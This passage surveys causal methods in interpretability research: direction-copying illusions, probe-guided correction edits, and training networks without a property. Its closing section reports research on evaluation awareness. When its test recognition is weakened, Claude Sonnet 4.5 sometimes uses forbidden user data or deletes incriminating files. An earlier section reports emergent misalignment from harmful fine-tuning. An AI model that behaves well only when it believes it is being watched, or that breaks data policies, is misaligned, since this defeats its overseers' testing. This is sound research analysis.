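Hidden pathways are a particular risk when researchers search for the direction that best produces the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that takes an input x, sets three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes x to the output.

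If we copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but it combines the first unit, which varies without affecting anything, with the second, which could affect the output but never varies. Copying along this direction makes a difference in the first unit change the second.

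Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the name task used in the studies of backup heads. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which name came first. They searched two places in layer 8, the internal activations of its MLP (a block that processes each word's vector separately) and the main vector that successive layers read and add to. The table shows how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names each copy removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

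| Part copied | Reduction in score gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the main vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire main vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

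Removing the part of the MLP direction that is disconnected from the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly favors the right name. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the main vector passes the same checks, so they object to some results of the search, not to the method in general. They recommend searching in places like the main vector, where information cannot bypass the edit.

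Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the first check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The check would therefore rule out a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

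This calculation keeps the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, copying along it gives the full 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the check fails to single out the illusory direction in this network. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that natural activations usually vary in some ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may have a disconnected part.

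They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. A reduction in the score gap can be misleading, because if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap would halve but the model would still give the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change it.

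The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the information. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the main vector and 4% through the MLP. Copying the entire MLP activation tests more directly whether GPT-2's answer depends on the name order represented there, and it gives no sign that it does, although the learned direction alone would have suggested so.

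Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if we split a vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, copying from 5 into 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, copying along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and copying the third unit raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of copying the whole vector.

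A search that rewards larger effects will favour directions whose influence the rest of the vector normally cancels. For film reviews in six small models, directions found this way just before the output had between 2.0 and 4.8 times the effect of switching the entire input. Searching instead for directions that matched the effect of the real input removed most of the excess. Researchers should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place. But a match doesn't guarantee that only the intended property changed, since the illusory direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

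### What the validation probes stand in for

Measurements of completeness and selectivity are only as reliable as the validation probes, which stand in for the network's later layers. If a probe can no longer detect a property but the later layers can, measured completeness will be too high, and the researcher may mistake an incomplete removal for evidence that the network doesn't use the property. Rozanova and colleagues' attempt to delete the correct answer from RoBERTa's vectors failed in this way. A probe may also be sensitive to changes that don't affect the later layers. Measured selectivity will then be too low, and the researcher may dismiss a sound result.

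Canby and colleagues reduced the first risk by choosing the most accurate probe for each property, which was always nonlinear. With linear probes, the removal methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of methods by reliability stayed the same. Harding's conditions are stricter because they cover every plausible probe and every rival property. Canby and colleagues' selectivity scores cover only whether one other noun is singular or plural, so an edit could score well on selectivity and still destroy information about tense or sentence structure.

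Researchers can check for side effects without probes by testing the network's own answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B to replace one concept with another, then applied the same edit to questions about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. The paper's method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change and made 21% of the unrelated answers wrong. A method based on averaging inputs scored only 0.16 for the intended change but made 6% of the unrelated answers wrong. This check can detect damage only on the questions researchers ask.

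## Correction experiments: would a failed system have succeeded?

Correction experiments start with a network's failures, such as the imagined rejection of the sentence about waltzes, and check whether installing the true value of the property improves the output. Most of the experiments so far started with inputs on which the network succeeded.

### Moving a vector until the probe reads the true value

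Training a probe changes its weights. Gradient-based correction keeps those weights fixed and changes the vector instead:

h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ − α∇L(h⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here h⁽⁰⁾ is the original vector and L is the probe's penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the true value. The gradient ∇L shows how quickly the penalty would rise as each number in the vector increased. The rule changes each number in the direction that lowers the penalty, by an amount that depends on the step size α, and repeats until the probe gives the true value a high enough probability.

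The earlier vector (−1, 1) comes from a sentence with a singular subject, but the number probe σ(2x₁) gives "singular" a probability of only 0.12. With natural logarithms and α = 0.5, the first step moves x₁ from −1 to −0.12 and raises the probability to 0.44. Two more steps raise it to 0.71 and then 0.81.

These steps also disturb the question probe σ(x₁ + x₂), which moves from 0.50 to 0.85. Harding therefore suggests adding a term to the penalty for each property Y that should stay the same:

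L(h⁽ᵏ⁾) = −log p + Σ λ_Y C(g_Y(h⁽⁰⁾), g_Y(h⁽ᵏ⁾))

C is the cross-entropy between the probe g_Y's original prediction and its current one, and λ_Y sets the weight given to that property. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two predictions match, so the new terms have no effect on the first step but penalize any later change in the predictions.

In the example, a large weight on the question probe would push the edit towards vectors like (1, −1). There, the number probe gives "singular" 0.88 and the question probe returns to 0.50, but the tense probe σ(2x₂) falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The penalty protects only the properties the researcher lists, and because the vector has only two numbers, no edit can give all three probes the intended outputs.

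### Repairing agreement errors

The best-known correction experiment, in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), predates Harding's definitions. It used an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The model had to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one when at least three words separated the verb from its subject. The test had 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type.

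Giulianelli and colleagues first used probes to find out where the errors began. A probe on the memory of the network's second layer read the number of the verb with 91% accuracy on sentences the network got right and 65% on sentences it got wrong. The difference was already present at the subject. On the sentences the network got wrong, the probe's accuracy fell below 50% after a distracting noun of the opposite number. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information. But when a property has two values, a probe with accuracy below 50% is reading the wrong value more often than the right one, which looks more like misrepresentation.

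They then paused the network just after the subject, moved its activations slightly towards the subject's true grammatical number, and let it read the rest of the sentence without further changes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and the size of the test.

| Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (41) | 78.1% | 85.4% | 3 of 9 |
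| Nonsense (369) | 70.7% | 75.6% | 18 of 108 |

In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network at first scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" scored higher, mainly because the score of "suggest" fell. The scores of the words in between barely changed, and Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong side effects on a small set of other sentences.

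They did not report what happens after a random edit of the same size, or after an edit towards the wrong number. Still, a random edit would probably have lowered accuracy, because far more of the network's original answers were right than wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that the network used the number it stored at the subject, but weaker evidence about why it failed. The edit repaired about one error in six, and only three of those repairs were in the original sentences. Some of the other errors may have had different causes, or one small step may have been too weak to repair them.

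In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) made gradient-based edits to BERT's representation of sentence structure. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Editing the representation toward either structure shifted BERT's choice toward the matching verb. The same kind of edit had little consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions, which suggested that this version did not use sentence structure.

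That conclusion was premature. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that either half of the question-answering model's vector carried almost as much information about a word's place in the sentence structure as the whole vector did. A probe could therefore learn to use one copy of the information while the model used another. To prevent this, they hid random parts of the vector while training the probe, so it had to use all the copies. On one set of ambiguous sentences, second-layer edits made with the new probes shifted the model's predictions by roughly 20%, compared with at most 2% with the old ones.

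Tucker and colleagues could then attempt a correction. They wrote 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The word "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Installing the correct structure at layer 4 generally improved the model's answers. They had chosen that layer using separate questions with different words, so its success on the test did not influence the choice. Without the new probes, researchers might have tried a correction, seen little improvement, and wrongly ruled out misrepresentation.

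### Three diagnoses of one wrong answer

A network can fail because it never represents a property, misrepresents it on a particular input, or represents it correctly but doesn't use it. These diagnoses lead to different predictions.

| Diagnosis | Probe on inputs in general | Probe on the failed input | What should repair the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never represented | Fails | No meaningful reading | Training the network to represent the property |
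| Misrepresented | Succeeds | Wrong value | Installing the true value |
| Represented but unused | Succeeds | True value | Changing the later layers, or moving the information to where they can use it |

If no probe can read the property, researchers can't tell what its true value would look like in the vector, so they can't install it. They have to train the network to represent the property and then test it again. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, did something close to this with vision-language models, which add an image-processing network to a language model. Each test item was a short program that drew rectangles and trapeziums line by line in shuffled order, and the model had to count the shapes of each kind. Models that did well when given the picture did far worse when given only the program, and on that task they were no better than the text-only models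 they were built from.

Probes found no more visual structure in the vision-language models' vectors for these programs than in the text-only models' vectors. Singh and colleagues then trained a model to compute, from the program alone, the vectors it would have computed from the picture. This training included no counting or answers, yet the model got better at counting shapes from programs, even programs more complex than those it was trained on. The missing visual structure is therefore a plausible cause of the original failures. However, the probes did better than chance on both kinds of model, so the original vectors weren't entirely missing information about the shapes.

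Other failures occur even though probes can easily read the information the network needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found that probes could largely read the grammatical information a network needed to predict Basque word endings, even when the network chose the wrong ending.

In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They gave vision-language models six visual tasks, such as deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models often did little better than guessing, while a direct readout of their image-processing networks did much better. When Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer of the full models, accuracy stayed close to that of the image-processing network. Adjusting the prompt helped little, and further training helped most when it changed the language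 model.

This is good evidence that the problem lay in how the language model used the information. But further training can also teach a network a skill it never had, so this evidence doesn't isolate the step that went wrong. Other visual information is less stable. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply.

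The diagnosis can also depend on where in the network we look for the representation. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models that fail to recognise a concept that was missing from the paired examples used to connect their image and language parts, even though both parts had learned it. Such a model may count as representing the concept in a picture without using it if we test a vector in the image part, but as not representing it at all if we test a vector in the language part.

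Tucker and colleagues tested a correction on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model always answered yes, even when asked whether "The actor danced" follows from "The doctor near the actor danced", and so scored 50%. Its vectors contained information about sentence structure, but changing them to represent the correct structure didn't significantly change its accuracy, as we would expect if the model doesn't use that information.

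They conclude that the model may not use structure. However, their edits also had no effect on the answers of a version with extra training, even when the edits installed different readings of ambiguous sentences. That version scored 99% on sentences like the one about the doctor, so it must have told them apart somehow. It may have relied on a cue other than structure, or it may have used information in a form that the edits missed.

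### Information that arrives too late

A network may also represent a property correctly, but only after the layers that could have used it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a language model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they collected 202 to 595 prompts that the model got wrong even though it could supply both facts separately.

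Biran and colleagues tested what a vector encoded by copying it into another prompt and reading the description the model generated. In 41% to 78% of the failures, the vector for the last word of "the performer of Imagine", or of the equivalent phrase in other prompts, encoded the right person at some layer. They suspected that the person was often encoded too late, because the remaining layers might not store the second fact.

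They tested this by "back-patching". They recorded a vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer in the same position, so that it went through the layers in between again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Biran and colleagues counted a prompt as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of the prompts. The pairs aren't independent, and the successful ones clustered in particular layers, which luck wouldn't explain. But to estimate how many failures were due to lateness, researchers would need to choose a pair on one set of prompts, test it on another, and compare its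 success rate with the rate when they insert a vector from an unrelated prompt.

Researchers also disagree about whether models work through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same way of describing vectors on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They argue that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them, and that failures come from weak recall or poor selection. They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so their results don't directly contradict the account of Biran and colleagues, but they do make it risky to extend that account to longer chains.

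*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar delay in vision-language models. A model might recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier in a photograph but fail to say which country it is in, although the language model it was built from answers correctly when given the name. Of 14 vision-language models, 11 recalled facts less accurately than their original language models. In three models with large drops in accuracy, probes could identify the pictured object well only from the middle layers onwards, after the early layers that recall facts. In two models with little or no drop, probes could identify the object early on.

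For each of the three weaker models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the vision-language model got wrong and its original language model got right. They copied early-layer activations for the object's name from the language model into the vision-language model. This repaired 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% for inserting the same activations at random positions and 13% for back-patching.

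### Did the edit supply the answer?

An edit can fix an output without correcting a representation. The early layers in this last experiment recall facts, so the copied activations may already have contained "Argentina". Venhoff and colleagues also chose where to insert them by calculating which position would push the model most strongly towards the language model's answer, which was always correct in this test. The random-position control shows that the position matters, but not whether the copied activations carried the glacier's identity or its country.

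Even an edit that targets the right property can fix an error that the network's representation of that property didn't cause. Suppose a network outputs "waves" whenever a + b is positive, where a carries the subject's number and b carries some unrelated influence. In a sentence with a singular subject, a has its usual value of 1, but b is −2, so the total is −1 and the network outputs "wave". Raising a to 3 makes the total 1 and corrects the output, although the network had already represented the number correctly and the error came from b.

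The agreement experiment is open to a version of this objection, because its probes learned to read the number of the verb, which is almost the answer itself. But the edit was small, and Giulianelli and colleagues made it several words before the verb, so the network had to carry the change through the intervening words using its memory.

Several controls can distinguish an edit that corrects the network's representation from one that simply supplies the answer. Researchers can probe for the property before editing, then compare failures in which the probe reads a false value with failures in which it reads the true one. If misrepresentation is the cause, the edit should help mainly in the first group. Researchers can also limit the installed value to the range the network normally produces on inputs it gets right. In the example above, this limit would leave *a* at 1 and the answer wrong.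 Harding suggests comparing edits with random ones that move the vector the same distance.

A stronger control replaces the correct value with a false one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this on models that write out each step as they look up a chain of invented names. It replaces the activations for one step with those for a different name and checks whether the final answer changes to match, using a copy at a random position for comparison. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in the larger model. For the question about "Imagine", a researcher could substitute a different singer and check whether the model names that singer's spouse. An edit that only made "Yoko Ono" more likely would fail this test.

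Researchers can also ask several questions after the same edit. If an edit installs the identity of a glacier, it should help the language model say which country the glacier is in and how long it is. An edit that supplies "Argentina" would help only with the first question. Ideally, researchers would record the activations before the model sees any question, so that the activations can't depend on which question comes next.

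Another approach is to help the model use information it already has, without telling it the true value. When Venhoff and colleagues asked models to reason in writing before answering, the accuracy of Pixtral-Large, a vision-language model with 124 billion weights, rose from 56% to 71%. The accuracy of its original language model rose only from 68% to 72%. We would expect this if writing down the object's name made it available to the early layers. But written reasoning may also help in other ways, and one of the three weaker models did not improve. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the attention patterns of a model's own deep layers to highlight the relevant parts of an image. This improved accuracy in several families of models without any training.

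It also helps to correct an intermediate step and leave the network to work out the answer from it. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) tested two models that predict the results of actions in a simulated block-pushing task. Letting them observe the true state after the first action, instead of relying on their own prediction, reduced the shortfall from their wrong choices by about a quarter. This figure covers only the 221 of 300 scenes where the order of the actions made enough difference to the block's final position. The prediction errors therefore caused some of the bad choices, but most of the shortfall remained after the correction.

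## Training experiments: networks that never learned the property

The experiments described so far all edited a trained network. But "it would have failed without representing number" can also be a claim about a network that never learned to represent number.

The answer can be very different under the two readings. Suppose a network has to choose "is" or "are" in 100 sentences, and in 95 of them the first noun has the same grammatical number (singular or plural) as the subject. The network uses the subject's number and gets all 100 right. If we delete that information from the trained network, it has to guess and gets about 50 right. If we instead train a new network that can't represent the subject's number, it may learn to use the first noun's number and get 95 right.

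Conversely, a network may need a property while learning a skill but not afterwards. Training without the property would then do more harm than deleting it from the finished network.

### Training BERT without syntactic attention

During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out that experiments on a finished network can't show whether it needed these heads to learn grammar. They also warn that a structure may become "vestigial", meaning that the network no longer needs it, but removing it still does damage because other parts have become entangled with it.

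They therefore trained new copies of BERT from scratch and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_words measures how badly the network predicts hidden words. The sum covers pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps. In the grammar test, the network chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 50%.

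| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | Grammar test | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |

BERT trained with a constant penalty on syntactic attention scored 7 points lower than normal BERT, which beats guessing by 24 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention to handle complex grammar, but they add that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The network's loss fell suddenly at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, which they take as a sign of a competing strategy. When they removed the penalty well after that point, syntactic attention did not show its usual sudden growth.

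The penalty acts on attention weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the network lacks information about sentence structure. It may also harm the network in ways unrelated to sentence structure. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, "ugly" helps predict "nests" partly because of what the words mean, and the penalty discourages that connection.

### Properties the task does not require

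Researchers can also choose training data in which a property never varies, so that using it cannot help the network perform its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network only on past-tense sentences, and a probe could still read tense from it. They ran the same test with subjects that were always singular (102,452 sentence pairs) and with objects that were always singular (43,178 pairs), using four network designs for each property.

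For every design and property, probe accuracy differed by less than three points between networks trained on the constant data and networks trained on the same amount of mixed data. Pretrained word vectors don't account for all of this accuracy. When the networks started from random word vectors, probes still read tense from one design with 63.1% accuracy after constant-tense training and 63.8% after mixed training.

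The networks trained on constant data also did well at the task. On test pairs with the same constant value, they scored about one to four points higher than the networks trained on mixed data in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because their training data was more like the test. They didn't need examples of the other value to classify such pairs. But the property didn't vary in the test, so the scores can't show whether it helps when it varies.

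In an artificial version of the task, the network received two strings of letters, each beginning with "a" or "b", and had to classify whether their first letters matched. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, always after the first position. The "c" did not affect the correct answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with shorter activation vectors carried less information about "c" and did the task equally well.

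Training a network on a task that doesn't require a property therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will lack information about it. On Harding's stricter definition, these networks may not represent the property, because the task didn't require them to learn to use that information. But a researcher who wants the information to be absent has to remove it during training.

### Training a copy to forget

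Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, continue BERT's training so that it loses one concept and keeps another. They attach two extra classifiers, one for the concept BERT should forget and one for a control concept that it should retain. The loss is

L = L_words + L_next + L_control − λL_concept

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Both extra classifiers learn to predict their concepts as well as they can. Because of the minus sign, BERT's own weights change in the direction that makes the concept classifier do worse.

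The researchers then train one classifier for the task of interest on the original BERT and another on the altered copy. For each text, they add the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for each answer. If the original gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The final measure is the average effect over all test texts.

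To check this measure, Feder and colleagues built pairs of sentences that differed only in one concept and had a classifier identify each sentence's mood. To vary gender, for example, they changed "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" to "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". The concept's true effect is the average change in the original classifier's probabilities between the two sentences in a pair. They also varied how strongly gender or race correlated with mood in the data, and compared CausaLM with INLP, the method that deletes directions found by linear probes.

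| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.04. In a separate test on product and film reviews, the true effect of deleting all adjectives was 0.397, and CausaLM estimated 0.385. INLP greatly overestimated every effect in the table, possibly because it doesn't protect the control concept.

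CausaLM's relative error is larger for small effects. In the least correlated data, its estimate of the effect of race is more than three times the true value. One likely reason is that the measure adds up absolute differences, so any chance difference between two separately trained classifiers increases it.

The measure also doesn't show whether a network would have failed. To test that, we would have to compare the accuracy of the two classifiers. A classifier that has learned to associate a gender with a mood will sometimes be wrong because of a name, and forgetting gender should then make it more accurate. Feder and colleagues propose using their copies to reduce such bias.

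The new classifier learned its task from vectors that carried little information about gender, but the copy isn't a network that never learned the concept either.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Researchers can compare training histories with less computation by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 language models on bad medical advice. Models trained on such narrow harmful data often start giving harmful answers to other questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. After this training, the 32-billion-weight model gave coherent but misaligned answers about 21% of the time on eight general questions.

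The researchers used the model's misaligned answers to estimate a direction in its activation vectors that they describe as a misalignment persona. Deleting this direction from the finished model reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. About half of the misaligned answers therefore seem to have depended on the persona direction.

They also repeated the fine-tuning while steering the model away from such a direction by shifting its activation vectors the opposite way. Averaged over three training runs, misaligned answers became more common, though they should have become rarer if the model had simply learned less of the persona.

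| Model size | Normal fine-tuning | Steered away from persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) |
| 32 billion weights | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering. Suppose the model fits the medical data best when its vectors extend 2 units along the persona direction, and steering subtracts 4. Training can restore the best fit by raising the unsteered value to 6, which is where it stays once the steering stops. If this explanation is right, the experiment produced a model with more of the persona, so we can't learn from it how a model without the persona would behave.

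Other ways of blocking a direction may not create this pressure. Drake and Eberstadt report that fine-tuning orthogonally to the persona direction reduced misalignment. They expect the result to depend on the data. Blocking should work when the persona is only a shortcut to a lower training loss, but it may backfire when the persona is part of a more widely distributed solution.

Their experiments with insecure computer code show how a model can learn a task without such a shortcut. They trained the larger model on the same code either with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or by updating all the weights. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. The fully trained model did so only 0.3% of the time, although it still learned to write insecure code. Shifting the model towards the persona made it fit the code better before training, but made almost no difference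 after full training. So even if the LoRA model relied on the persona to write insecure code, the task would not necessarily require it.

Two training runs can also differ by chance, or because one hasn't run for long enough. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) reduces the differences due to chance by starting every run of a small transformer from the same initial weights and using the same training examples. The paper then blocks chosen directions in every weight update by replacing the gradient ∇ with ∇ − UUᵀ∇, where the columns of U are the directions to block. But training stopped after 10,000 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the blocked networks would have caught up with more training.

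### Silenced and destroyed brain areas

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats did far worse when a drug temporarily silenced part of their motor cortex. Yet rats in an earlier study could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days after permanent damage to the motor cortex. In one rat that had both procedures, the drug disrupted its movements, but it performed normally ten days after the permanent lesion.

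The same team found this pattern in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif made the birds' songs resemble the babbling of young birds, but birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that when an animal recovers from a lesion, either the damaged area was never directly involved or another area has compensated. Otchy and colleagues could rule out relearning, because the animals recovered their old movements and songs without practice. They call an area "instructive" if it supplies essential information for a behaviour, and "permissive" if the behaviour needs the area's activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it.

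A sudden deletion may likewise exaggerate how much a network needs a property. Letting the network adapt might reveal the exaggeration, but networks normally adapt through more training on the task, which amounts to practice and may teach the network a new way to get the answer. Rescaling the later layers' inputs, without training those layers on any correct answers, would be closer to the birds' recovery.

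*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) later found the opposite discrepancy by silencing only the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum, a deeper area involved in movement. Rats needed this pathway to learn a lever-pressing skill, but silencing it after they had learned the skill had no effect. Silencing the striatum's input from the thalamus disrupted the learned skill and prevented the rats from relearning it.

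### Claims about an existing network

Training experiments can't replace edits to the original network when the question is why that network got a particular sentence right. A new network that never learned the property may succeed by a route that the original never learned, so its success doesn't refute the claim that the original relied on the property. Its failure wouldn't confirm the claim either, because the property may have been necessary only for learning, as the pathway from the motor cortex was for the rats.

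One new network that chooses verbs correctly without representing grammatical number would refute the broader claim that any network of BERT's design must represent number to do so. A network's failure to choose verbs correctly is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the training may have been too short or the method of blocking number may have damaged something else. Ravichander and colleagues draw the same distinction for networks trained to suppress a property. If the network stays accurate, it doesn't need the property for the task, but a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the property matters.

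A network's success at a task shows that it didn't need a property only if the network really doesn't represent that property. When Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties with a method similar to CausaLM's, some information about those properties remained.

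## Deployed models: would they have passed safety tests without recognising them as tests?

Developers often test a language model's conduct by inventing a situation in which it could gain by misbehaving. For example, the model works as a company's assistant and learns from emails that it could delete evidence of its own misconduct without anyone noticing. Suppose the model leaves the evidence alone, but would have deleted it if it had not represented the situation as a test. Its good score is then weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

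Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", a term that implies nothing about consciousness. Sometimes a model writes in its answer or reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Researchers can also look for this recognition in the model's activations, where it may be present even if the model doesn't mention a test. Neither kind of evidence shows that the model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

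### Weakening the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes an experiment on whether the model's behaviour in safety tests depended on recognising them as tests. During training, the model had become more likely to write that a scenario was a test. Some features in its activations had also become more active on tests of misalignment, including one for fake or suspicious content and one for fictional content. Anthropic selected ten features that might support evaluation awareness, and four directions calculated from contrasting descriptions such as "fictional" and "real". It then repeated the tests while pushing the model's activations away from one feature or direction at a time.

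| Test | Stated awareness before | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, all fourteen edits made the model mention tests less often. Most produced misaligned actions on 1–5% of the prompts or on none. For comparison, Anthropic made edits of the same size with ten random features. These reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone was not enough to make the model misbehave. The comparison is less exact for the four contrast directions, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same size as the features.

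The 8–9% figure may be too high, because it comes from the most effective edits, at a strength Anthropic tuned to make the effects as visible as possible. It may also be too low, because each edit weakened only one direction, and others could still have carried the information that the scenario was a test. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11% of the prompts in the first test and over 40% in the second. The edits raised Sonnet 4.5's rate most of the way to Sonnet 4's on the first test but only a small part of the way on the second, where Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned a test every time.

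Harding counts worse behaviour as evidence of use only if it worsens in an expected way. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests, the edited model should treat the temptation as real and sometimes give in. One transcript fits this description. The model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Normally it left the data out. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was weakened, it wrote that using the data would violate the policy, then used it anyway to get a better result.

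Another transcript is harder to interpret. The unedited model refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. When a direction associated with testing was weakened, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the edited model wrote nothing about whether to delete the files, whereas unedited models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do write about the decision. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model carry out every available action without considering the ethics, or impaired its reasoning.

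We also can't be sure that only the intended property changed. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its directions combined recognition of tests with good conduct, because the contrasting descriptions did not mention conduct. But a model less inclined to see content as suspicious may also be less wary of harmful requests in real use. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, several edits increased misbehaviour more than random features did, mainly by making the model go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. Reduced wariness would explain this as well as reduced recognition of tests would. Anthropic excluded garbled answers, but a coherent answer can still come from activations that the model would never produce by itself.

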